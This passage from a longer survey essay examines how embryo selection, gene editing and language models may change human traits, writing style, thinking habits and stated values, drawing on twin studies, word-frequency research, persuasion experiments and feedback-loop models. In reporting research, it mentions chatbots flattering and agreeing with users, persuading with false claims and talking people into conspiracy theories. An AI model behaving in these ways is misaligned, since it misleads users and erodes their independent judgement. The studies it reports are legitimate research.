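
Drugs wear off, but a genetic change can pass to later generations. People who believe in a fixed human core sometimes point out that personality and social attitudes are partly heritable. Twin studies estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If the correlation for a trait is 0.45 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins, the simplest method doubles the difference and gives a heritability of 0.4. Estimates for personality are often around 0.4, but they are too high if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

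A heritability figure describes the differences among people in a particular population at a particular time, not how much the whole population could change. In the Danish twin research, genes had a growing influence on which women had larger families during the same decades that average family size was falling.

A low heritability estimate would not be evidence against a fixed human core either. Genes give almost everyone ten fingers, and many of the exceptions result from accidents, so the heritability of finger number can be low. Similarly, if common genes gave every human the same value, people would not differ in it, and a twin study would not detect the genetic influence.

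Heritability is a useful guide to what embryo selection could change. If people differ genetically in sociability or aggression, choosing which embryos to implant could shift the average of either trait. If the genes behind a trait were identical in everyone, there would be no differences to select for, and only gene editing could change it.

### How fast could parents shift a trait?

Companies already rank embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) by *polygenic score*, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is roughly

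*i* × √(*R*² / 2)

in standard deviations of the trait. Here *R*² is the share of the trait's variation in the population that the score predicts. The formula halves it because brothers and sisters differ less than strangers do. The other term, *i*, is how far the best of a group of embryos typically stands above the average one. For five embryos it is about 1.16.

Suppose the score predicts 8% of the variation in some personality trait, which is probably generous. Half of that is 4%, the square root of 4% is 0.2, and multiplying by 1.16 gives a gain of 0.23 standard deviations. A child who would otherwise have been average would be expected to rank higher on that trait than 59% of today's population.

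If all parents did this and chose for the same trait in the same direction, and every chosen embryo became a healthy baby, the population average would rise by 0.23 standard deviations per generation. By comparison, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% to 71% in 26 years. That is a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations, assuming attitudes follow a bell curve and people say yes above some fixed point on it. Embryo selection would need five generations, or about 150 years, to move a trait that far.

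These assumptions all favour selection. If only one birth in fifty involved selection, the average would move by less than 0.005 standard deviations per generation. If parents wanted different things, the effects of their choices would partly cancel out, and parents who also selected for health or height would gain less on each trait. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* reports that many of the supposed genetic effects in these scores reflect where people live and how well off they are, which would not help parents choose among their own embryos.

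Having more embryos to choose from would bring diminishing returns. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that the startup Conception is trying to make human eggs from blood cells, which could give parents hundreds of embryos. But the best of a hundred stands only about 2.5 standard deviations above average, roughly double the gain from choosing among five. With a brain emulation, the owner might edit the copied brain directly instead of selecting embryos.

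### Embryo screening and editing in 2026

Companies already sell embryo screening, and some claim their algorithms can estimate an embryo's future intelligence and personality. According to City News Service, a full cycle costs between $50,000 and $200,000, and hundreds of children had been born this way by 2025. Live Science calls the industry dangerously underregulated, at least in the United States.

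Embryo editing is much further behind. American law forbids using edited embryos to create babies, and Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering such experiments, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and spent three years in prison. Newer methods are more precise, but most scientists still think it is too early to try again.

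At least two American startups, Origin Genomics and Preventive, are working on it anyway. Origin tests gene editors on donated embryos that carry serious inherited diseases, and it tests editors that AI helped design on other human cells. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes to persuade Congress to lift the ban and says her only interest is in healthy children. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that he doesn't believe such companies and thinks they really aim to improve babies. Others in the field are open about wanting that. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting in Berkeley where people discussed engineering smarter and stronger children. The physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded a screening company, predicted there that historians would remember the meeting as part of the moment when "humans seized control of their own evolution".

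Gene editing works best on diseases caused by a single faulty gene. Personality depends on thousands of variants, each with a tiny and uncertain effect, so editing a handful of them would barely change it. For now, drugs can change what people want much faster than gene editing can.

### Factor X

Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that governments should restrict such tools. He thought that if everything accidental about a person were taken away, such as colour, class, looks and talent, something would remain that entitles every human to equal respect. He called this "Factor X" and thought it lay in the way capacities such as reason, language and emotion come together in a whole human being, rather than in any one of them. He also thought it depended on a genetic inheritance that all humans share, so if some families engineered their children to be different, the basis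 for treating everyone as equals might disappear.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's reply, "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005), argued that dignity depends much more on what a being is and could become than on where its nature came from. On this view, a posthuman, a descendant with abilities far beyond those of present humans, could have as much dignity as anyone alive today. Bostrom noted that a hunter-gatherer might already regard modern people as posthuman. He also argued that societies have learned to give full moral standing to more and more kinds of people, and could do so again. The history of abolition only partly supports him, since the law came to protect people whom most abolitionists still thought inferior.

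Fukuyama's definition of human nature causes a further problem for him. He defines it as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species because of its genes, which is close to Machery's field guide. But knowing which traits are typical isn't enough to decide which to keep. If most parents selected against anger, calm people would become typical, and human nature by his definition would change. Allen Buchanan made the related point in "Human Nature and Enhancement" (2009) that human nature includes bad traits as well as good ones, so the fact that a trait belongs to it is no reason to preserve it. The readiness to turn against outsiders in frightening times, which he and Powell later described, would be an obvious trait to weaken.

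Fukuyama's better argument is that good and bad traits are tied together. He suggested that people who never felt jealousy might never feel love either. Evidence from drugs makes this more plausible. A medicine for stiff limbs can make people gamble. Semaglutide reduced heavy drinking and, in small groups of volunteers, also reduced smoking and cannabis use. Different wants seem to share brain mechanisms, so trying to weaken one may weaken others by mistake. Buchanan could accept this as a reason to go slowly and test carefully, without accepting that human nature is worth protecting for its own sake.

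We can judge a change in what people want by asking whether they endorse it on reflection, a test that doesn't depend on human nature. It works fairly well for adults taking a pill, because they can compare life on and off the drug. It works badly for embryos, because a girl whose parents selected her to be contented would probably be content with their choice. Her parents' approval is no better as a test, because they would be judging by the same values they are trying to pass on.

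In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) thinks embryo editing would tighten the feedback loop between cultural and biological evolution. Culture would influence which genes parents chose, and those genes would influence what the next generation wanted. This would not necessarily speed up change. For example, an insular religious group that selected embryos for obedience might keep more of its young people, which could help the group stay the same.

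## Language models and the way people write and think

Unlike drugs and gene editing, which change people through their bodies, chatbots can influence people only through words, but they already reach far more people. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, has more than 900 million weekly users (Contractor and Reyes, 2026, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*).

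ChatGPT runs on a *language model*, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. A language model can write for people without changing their own habits. People can also pick up words it uses especially often and use them when they speak or write without it. It can also change how they think, for example by leading them to give up sooner on hard problems. Only this last effect would be a change in cognitive style, and it is the hardest to measure.

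### AI in scientific papers

The clearest measurements are of text. Dmitry Kobak's group in Tübingen looks for words that language models overuse. It began this work in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) and has identified 379 marker words, such as "delves" and "potential", that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak analysed nearly 1.2 million papers for the latest update, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026).

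Their method compares how many abstracts contain a marker word with how many would have done so without AI. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these". The trend from 2018 to 2022 predicts only 33%. Suppose that authors used AI for a share *β* of all abstracts. Then

*q* = (1 − *β*) × *p* + *β* × *a*

where *q* is the share of all abstracts that contain the word, *p* is the share of unaided abstracts that do, and *a* is the share of AI-assisted abstracts that do. Nobody knows *a*, but it can't be more than 1, so

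*β* ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with the 33% expected without AI. Dividing that 17-point difference by the 67% of abstracts that would not otherwise have contained the word gives 25%, so authors used AI for at least that share of abstracts. Earlier researchers would have subtracted 33 from 50 and got 17%, which is too low because many of the AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway.

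Searching for a single word misses every AI-assisted paper without that word. The team therefore counts papers that contain at least one word from a group, choosing the group that gives the highest estimate without too much statistical error. In simulated data, where the team knew the right answer, the method came within two percentage points of it.

| Signs of AI help in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
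| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 89% is the share of papers whose authors used AI at all, even for only a few sentences, not the share of text that AI wrote. The team found signs of AI in 68% of random 255-word passages from discussion sections but only 32% of those from methods sections. Use also varies greatly between countries, with 2025 estimates of 85% in South Korea and 28% in Britain.

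Biomedical writing from different countries has become more alike as a result. Before 2023, papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers contained far fewer of the marker words than papers from other countries. By 2025 the difference had almost disappeared. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) similarly finds that the traces a writer's native language leaves in English abstracts have weakened since language models appeared. They weakened much more when the researchers had one model rewrite every abstract. The researchers regard that experiment as an upper bound, because real authors use AI more selectively.

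A Korean biologist who asks a chatbot to polish her English may reason about her experiments exactly as she did before. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) argues that using AI can also change the conclusions scientists draw. Counts of the marker words that signal AI use can't detect such a change.

The counts also can't fully separate AI's writing from human imitation of it. If scientists have picked up these words and now use them unaided, the method treats their papers as AI-assisted. Holzwarth and colleagues think imitation is a smaller and slower effect. They cite a 2025 survey in which more than 70% of researchers said they used AI to help write.

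### Words that people picked up

Speech is better evidence of imitation than writing, because people can't paste a chatbot's words into an unscripted conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues first looked at about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube (*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, 2024) and found that speakers had begun to use more words typical of ChatGPT. Because academics often read from notes, the team then turned to podcasts. The latest version of the paper covers 824,634 episodes up to April 2026. The team kept only conversations that a trained classifier judged spontaneous, from signs such as hesitations and corrections.

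To find the words ChatGPT uses more often than people do, the researchers had several versions of its language model edit texts by humans and compared the results with the originals. For each of these words, they then built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do. They chose the mix so that its use followed the same trend as the original word's use before ChatGPT's release. If the word then becomes more common than its control, the gap is an estimate of ChatGPT's effect. The table shows the gap for "delve".

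| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science and technology | +44% | –15% |
| Education | +32% | –11% |
| Business | +31% | –30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | –35% |

Words other than "delve" also became more common. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 were used more after its release and 8 were used less. Chance could easily explain many of these changes, but 13 of the increases and 2 of the decreases were statistically convincing.

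To test whether ChatGPT had only adopted words that were already becoming popular, the researchers repeated their analysis with 28 false release dates, all well before the real one, and found no rise after them. "Meticulous" and "boast" have no particular connection with AI, so their rise probably didn't come from people discussing a new topic, as the rise of "vaccine" did during the pandemic. A speaker may have picked up a word from a colleague or an AI-written article instead of from ChatGPT itself, which would still be an indirect influence of AI. The results might not hold for people who don't make podcasts, or for languages other than English.

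The team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" or "cup". After the game and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. People pick up words from one another to a similar degree, so the effect doesn't depend on anything special about AI, but one chatbot talks to millions of people at once.

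Use of "delve" then fell below its old level. People had begun to recognise it as a sign of AI, and OpenAI's later models also used it less, so speakers may have been avoiding the word on purpose or imitating the newer models. Deliberate avoidance seems more likely, because words that ChatGPT avoids did not generally become rarer in podcasts. "Showcase" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, stayed more common. Vocabulary can therefore change within a year or two and change back almost as fast, but none of this shows that podcasters think differently.

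### American suggestions for Indian writers

People who write with AI mix its words with their own. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: descriptions of a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to get suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which offered up to ten words whenever the writer paused. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and always Christmas for the festival.

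The researchers measured how similar the essays were on a scale with a maximum of 1. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 when neither used AI and 0.54 when both did. To find out which group's writing had shifted towards the other's, they also compared essays when only one of the two writers had used AI. AI suggestions moved Indian essays towards unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays towards unaided Indian ones by only 0.12.

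The researchers also trained a program to guess each writer's nationality. It correctly identified the nationality for 90.6% of the essays written without AI and 83.5% of those written with suggestions. For the emails, which hardly mention anything specific to either country, its accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 60%, not much better than guessing. Corrections to the Indians' grammar can't explain the result, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups. Some of the content changed too. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while another who used suggestions wrote about sweets, family gatherings and warmth.

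The study is small, and its similarity test overstates how certain the result is by treating almost 7,000 pairs of essays as separate evidence, although they came from 118 people. About half the text in the Indians' AI-assisted essays came from the AI. The writing that became more American was therefore partly the AI's, and the experiment can't show whether the Indians themselves would write differently the next day.

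### When the tool is gone

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's ideas stay alike after they stop using AI. For a week, 61 Chinese university students did creative tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick. Half used ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth. Their ideas were more original while they had it, and on the sixth day they scored 40 for novelty, compared with 15 for the other group. Most of this advantage disappeared as soon as they lost the tool.

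The sameness seemed to last longer. At the start, ideas were about equally similar in both groups. Thirty days later, when everyone worked alone to think of uses for a sponge, similarity was 0.39 among those who had used ChatGPT and 0.33 among the others. This is the best evidence that AI leaves people's ideas more alike, but it comes from a single task and a few dozen students. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the ChatGPT group still had slightly more novel ideas by then.

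Contractor and Reyes got a different result in a larger experiment. They randomly assigned 211 American students to write an essay on a technical topic with or without access to AI. A detector classified 22 percentage points more of the text as machine-written in the group with access than in the group without it. But the essays from the group with access were no more alike than the others, either that day or a week later, when everyone wrote without AI.

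They suggest that essay questions allow many good answers, so writers don't converge. This can't be the whole explanation, because there are also many ways to use a sponge or describe a festival. The students had all received an introductory reading on their topic, so their essays may have been very similar even without the chatbot. They could also choose when to consult it, while the suggestions in the Indian and American experiment appeared automatically. How much AI makes people alike may depend on whether they ask it questions or let it finish their sentences.

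### Effort, memory and learning

The best-known study of AI and thinking is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna's team at the MIT Media Lab. The team used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. The researchers called this reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

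Unsurprisingly, people remember less of an essay when a machine helps to write it, and their brains do less work during the writing. More worryingly, one study found that people who had used ChatGPT were still less engaged when they wrote without it in its last session. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in that session. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) object to its small sample and to how it analysed and reported the brain recordings, and they recommend a more conservative interpretation. The study is too small to establish lasting effects, but it does give researchers a reason to look for them.

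Larger experiments have measured performance instead of brain activity. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better with AI's help, but once they had to work alone, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had not had that help. Liu suggests that getting instant answers teaches people to expect them. If that expectation became a general habit, it would be a change in cognitive style.

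In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, by contrast, students with access to AI learned more. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to study a topic and write an essay on it, then took a test without help. The students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The AI group also broke the test's rules more often, which may account for about a fifth of the gain. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen.

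How students used the chatbot seems to matter. Most users asked it to explain things, and they appeared to keep part of their advantage. Those who only had it write for them handed in much better essays on the day but did no better than the control group a week later. But only six or seven students did this, and they had chosen to, so they may have been less interested in the subject from the start.

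These results and Liu's can both be right, because an explanation can teach something, while a ready answer removes the reason to struggle with a problem. Contractor and Reyes compared 14 other experiments and found that AI raised test scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. But some of those experiments tested special tutoring programs that give hints instead of answers. They also cite research that points to harm, at least for some users. Software developers who learned a new programming library with AI did substantially worse on a later test without it.

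The fixed study time also hides a likely harm. Outside a laboratory, students who can get an answer in seconds may study less. *PAUSE* describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million exercises on an online tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on the kinds of problem AI could solve, and they later remembered less of that material in supervised tests. Other changes in the same years can't be ruled out as causes, but the drop was specific to problems AI could solve.

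*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) raises the possibility that students who delegate their thinking become worse at it and then have to delegate more. It found that older students and those with more experience of AI were not automatically more careful users. That makes it less likely that students will grow out of the habit, but it doesn't show that this decline is happening. The experiment with Chinese students followed them for only about a month after they lost the tool, and Contractor and Reyes' experiment followed people for about a week. Luria's peasants took a year or two of school to learn to sort things by category, so such short experiments could miss a similar change already under way.

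### Drift as a hypothesis

*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) describes how many small effects could add up to a lasting change. In this account, a person asks a chatbot questions that reflect what she already believes. The chatbot tends to agree with her and adapts its answers to her preferences. She trusts the answers because they are fluent, and she leaves some of the checking to the chatbot. After many conversations, she asks a narrower range of questions and feels surer of her conclusions, although she has learned nothing new.

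They use *cognitive drift* to mean the gradual change in her beliefs, confidence and standards of evidence. *Behavioural drift* is the resulting change in what she does, such as delegating more tasks or sharing political claims she hasn't checked. Her habits could then influence relatives who never use a chatbot, and eventually a whole society's standards of evidence.

This account draws partly on existing research, which shows that people's prior beliefs influence how they search for information and that language models tend to agree with their users. The hypothesis is that these tendencies reinforce each other over months, that users fail to notice, and that the effect spreads to people around them. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues present no new data on any of this. They illustrate it with news reports, including one about a lawyer who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented, but a few striking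 cases can't show what usually happens.

They also don't think drift is always harmful, since people can learn a great deal from repeated conversations. To test the idea, researchers would have to follow the same people for a long time and record how they search, when they stop and what they check. Randomly choosing which of them get access to a chatbot would help, because people who rely on chatbots may already have been less inclined to check things.

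### One style or many?

In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), Zhivar Sourati and colleagues predict that language models will make people more alike. The models favour common words and ideas. Sourati's team argues that as people rely on them to write and solve problems, those patterns will displace more individual ways of speaking, seeing things and reasoning. Cognitive drift, if it is real, could have the opposite effect, because each user's chatbot would reinforce different beliefs.

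The evidence for their case is good when it comes to writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that the same team analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models made writing simpler and more uniform. It also summarises experiments in which AI-assisted essays and brainstormed ideas became more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), writers who got story ideas from a language model produced stories that readers found more creative and enjoyable, especially if the writers were not very creative to begin with. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the tool, even though the stories written with its help resembled one another more than the unaided ones did.

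The evidence that language models affect thought is much weaker. Sourati's analysis found that the core content of the texts stayed the same while the style changed. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most studies compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, so they provide little evidence about people who use AI as an aid. A single writer's range can also grow while differences between groups shrink. The Indian writers used a wider variety of words with suggestions, which brought them level with the Americans. Podcasters who picked up words common in ChatGPT's output did not generally abandon the words that are rare in it.

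Future models might make writing more varied. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) notes that more capable models could adapt better to each context and develop more distinct styles, though it is unclear whether they will. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that using several assistants with different roles might expose writers to more ideas than using one, but could also distract them. A chatbot that learned each user's style might preserve differences between writers that today's suggestions remove. These hopes are reasonable, but so far there is much better evidence that models make writing more alike than that they make it more varied.

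A rapid move towards one style is also different from lasting acceleration. Suppose everyone moves half the remaining distance towards a language model's style each year. Someone who starts 100 units away moves 50 units in the first year, 25 in the second, 12.5 in the third and about 6 in the fourth. Change is fast at first but almost stops within a few years. After four years, the differences between people have also shrunk to a sixteenth of their original size. With fewer styles in use, writers have fewer alternatives to copy when they tire of the common one.

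After that, most further change would have to come from people who rebel against the common style or from companies that alter their models. Both happened with "delve". A company can change its model's style in a single update, so language could keep changing quickly even after most of the variety had gone. Millions of people could shift at once in a direction set by a few companies, whether or not the companies intended it.

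## Chatbots and what people say they value

People can pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without changing what they want. To find out whether chatbots change that too, researchers have to ask them, and what researchers learn depends on whether the questions are about beliefs, opinions or values. A *belief* is either true or false, such as "The moon landings were faked." An *opinion* is a judgement for or against something in particular, such as "The government should raise the retirement age." A *value* is something a person cares about for its own sake, such as honesty or success. Someone can change her mind about the moon landings or the retirement age without changing any of her values. Most experiments with chatbots have measured beliefs or opinions, and few have measured values.

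### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a short conversation changes which values people put first. They used a standard questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts values into four groups. The questionnaire contains 57 short portraits of people and what matters to them, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar they are to each person.

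| Group of values | Examples | Focus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness to change | Independence, new experiences | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, tradition | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Care for others, tolerance | Social |

The main score is a person's average rating of the personal portraits minus her average rating of the social ones. Someone who rates every portrait 5 scores zero, as does someone who rates every portrait 3, so the score measures a person's priorities rather than how high her ratings are overall. The team split the questionnaire into three sets of 19 portraits so that nobody saw the same portrait twice.

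The experiment had three phases. In each phase, 200 American adults read a real request for advice from the website Reddit, wrote a reply and filled in one set of portraits. Every request set personal interests against duties to other people. One writer, for example, had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner was happy. (The order of the requests and portraits varied between participants.)

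Only the second phase involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed the request for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of the main considerations. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or argue for any value.

Compared with people who only read the summary, people who talked with ChatGPT shifted their priorities towards personal focus by 0.43 points. The shift was 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. A shift of 0.43 is equivalent to rating three of the seven personal portraits in a set one point higher and changing nothing else. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, and people did not report caring much less about others.

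By the third phase, the differences between the chatbot users and the readers had shrunk to between –0.06 and 0.08, which could easily be due to chance. About a third of the shrinkage came from the readers also drifting towards personal focus, and the rest came from the chatbot users moving back.

Rahman and colleagues think the conversations briefly made some values more prominent in people's minds, without changing how much they cared about them in general. They suspect the three chatbots pushed people in the same direction because all three lean towards the individualism of rich Western countries, but the experiment didn't test this. The conversations made the second phase about four minutes longer, and the experiment didn't include anyone who discussed the request with another person, so talking it over with a friend for ten minutes might have had the same effect.

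We can't infer much about years of use from this experiment. A typical session lasted 29 minutes, so the third phase came only minutes after the second. With 50 people in each group, a small lasting effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Repeated shifts might add up, or people might get used to chatbots and stop being influenced by them. A temporary shift could also have permanent results if it comes during a major decision. Someone who consults a chatbot about a job offer may accept the job while ambition is on her mind, and ten years in that job could change her values more than any conversation.

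### Opinions move further, then mostly move back

Deliberate attempts to change people can have longer effects. In a 2014 experiment without AI, cited by Rahman and colleagues, Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv used a 30-minute exercise to make people value kindness more, and could still detect the effect four weeks later. Rahman and colleagues also describe a study by Teng's team in which a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements did so in five minutes. The change lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. However, a change in people's moral judgements doesn't necessarily mean that their values have changed.

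Writing assistants can change people's opinions without being asked for advice. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch's team had people write about a policy issue with a language model that favoured one side, and their views shifted toward that side. Newer research that Rahman and colleagues cite found that most people did not notice such influence and that warnings did not reduce it. An interactive assistant also changed opinions more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text.

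The best-known result on beliefs comes from a study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), in which a chatbot discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) reports that belief fell by 20% on average and stayed lower for at least two months. A belief may be easier to change permanently than a value, because a person who learns that a claim is false has little reason to believe it again. Later work by Costello's team found that chatbots can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

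*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI with human persuaders. In the first three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

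| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Online workers who did well in a persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. The researchers told it to persuade with facts, which Hackenburg's earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had found to be the most effective strategy. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the team limited AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, so AI could push opinion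 in a harmful direction even if the facts did not support it.

In September 2026 the team questioned 2,782 of these people again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The team had registered the main experiments in advance, but not this follow-up. The American panel surveys also found few lasting changes of opinion.

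The fourth experiment came closer to testing a value, because it measured what people did. People talked with AI or a professional fundraiser about the charity Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to it. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21p and fundraisers by 7p. When people got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Donating such small sums is a weak test of generosity, but the result suggests that AI increased the first donation without making people lastingly more generous.

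So one conversation has little lasting effect, but nobody has tested the effect of many. Ten conversations about the same policy could leave a shift of 19 points if each added another 1.9, or little more than 1.9 if each only restored what had faded since the last one.

### Small biases that grow

Repetition matters even more if AI and its users influence each other. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) report a series of experiments with 1,401 people in which small biases grew as people interacted with AI, and grew significantly more than when people interacted with one another. They say this is because AI systems tend to exaggerate the biases they learn and because people see AI differently from how they see other people. Participants were often unaware of the AI's influence.

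An AI system can exaggerate a bias in the people it learns from. Suppose 55% of people say that an ambiguous face looks sad. If a program earns a point each time it matches a person's answer, its best strategy is to say "sad" every time. People who consult it will then always see the answer "sad", even though they were almost evenly divided. If 60% of them now say "sad", the next program will learn from people who are more biased than before.

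These experiments show that feedback can speed up change, at least in a direction people already lean. But they tested judgements of perception, emotion and other people, often in simple laboratory tasks, so they don't show that values grow more extreme in the same way.

A chatbot that flatters its users may also reinforce what they already think. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises research by Myra Cheng's team (2026), which found that flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel or try to repair it. People still trusted the flattering chatbot more and preferred it. Such users might value friendship as much as before but would have less reason to question how they treat their friends.

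### A model in which AI holds people back

These experiments suggest that AI could speed up changes in opinion. Two mathematical models predict that it could slow change down or stop it. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, imagine a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are a point in space, and four forces move it:

- experience, which pulls people towards the values that work best in the world as it is now
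- friends, who pull them towards the average of their own values
- the assistant, which pulls them towards its picture of what they value
- random exploration

In symbols, at each step

change in *V* = *w*(*E* − *V*) + *s*(*F* − *V*) + *α*(*M* − *V*) + noise

change in *M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

where *V* is the person's values, *E* is the values that suit the world, *F* is the average of her friends' values and *M* is the assistant's picture of her. The letters *w*, *s* and *α* give the strength of each pull, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its picture.

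The assistant learns about its user from her past, so *M* is always a little out of date. If the world changes and she starts to adapt, the assistant pulls her back towards the person she used to be. Leaving out friends and noise, and letting the world change at a steady speed *v*, her values end up behind it by

(*v* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*)

Without an assistant, *α* is zero and the lag is *v* / *w*. With the team's standard settings, *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. Her values still change as fast as the world does, but they reach each new position later.

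People also influence the world they adapt to, for example through laws and institutions. When Tomašev and colleagues add this to the model, the assistant slows change in both people and institutions. People adapt late, so institutions change late, which gives people less to adapt to. The team calls this "double stagnation". The table applies their equations with *w* at 0.05 and *λ* at 0.1. Its last column assumes that institutions follow people as quickly as people learn from experience.

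| Assistant's pull (*α*) | Lag, compared with no assistant | Steps for the gap to halve, late in the recovery from a sudden change | Speed of change when institutions follow people, as a share of the outside change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 14 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 32 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 89 | 1/7 |

The danger that Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in would be more accurately called a very long delay. If the world stops changing, the assistant eventually catches up with its user and its pull disappears. The model doesn't define how long a time step is, so the delay could last weeks or decades.

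The slowdown follows mostly from the basic model's assumption that an assistant can only pull its user towards her own past. A real assistant also tells her about new research, foreign customs and arguments she has never heard. That would strengthen the pull of experience, *w*, and could shorten the lag. Faster updating would also reduce the slowdown. If *λ* were 1 instead of 0.1, an assistant with a pull of 0.1 would lengthen the lag by only a tenth.

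The model also predicts that strong social influence will erase differences between groups. If one group's circumstances favour a value of +1 and another's favour –1, both can end up near 0, which suits neither. This result comes entirely from the influence of friends and doesn't depend on AI. But in an extended version of the model, where a company gives every assistant the same values, groups become more alike even when friends have little influence.

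The team suggests weakening an assistant's influence whenever its user's values no longer suit the world. Somebody would have to decide which values suit the world, and the assistant would have to know them. The model treats every change in the world as one that people should follow, though the team acknowledges that some changes are harmful. If a government began to take away people's rights, an assistant that reminded them of their old values would be helping them.

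### One AI for everybody

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers a single AI that learns from all its users. Language models learn from what people write, people learn from the models, and the next models learn from those people. The paper argues that this loop could entrench common views, even false or harmful ones.

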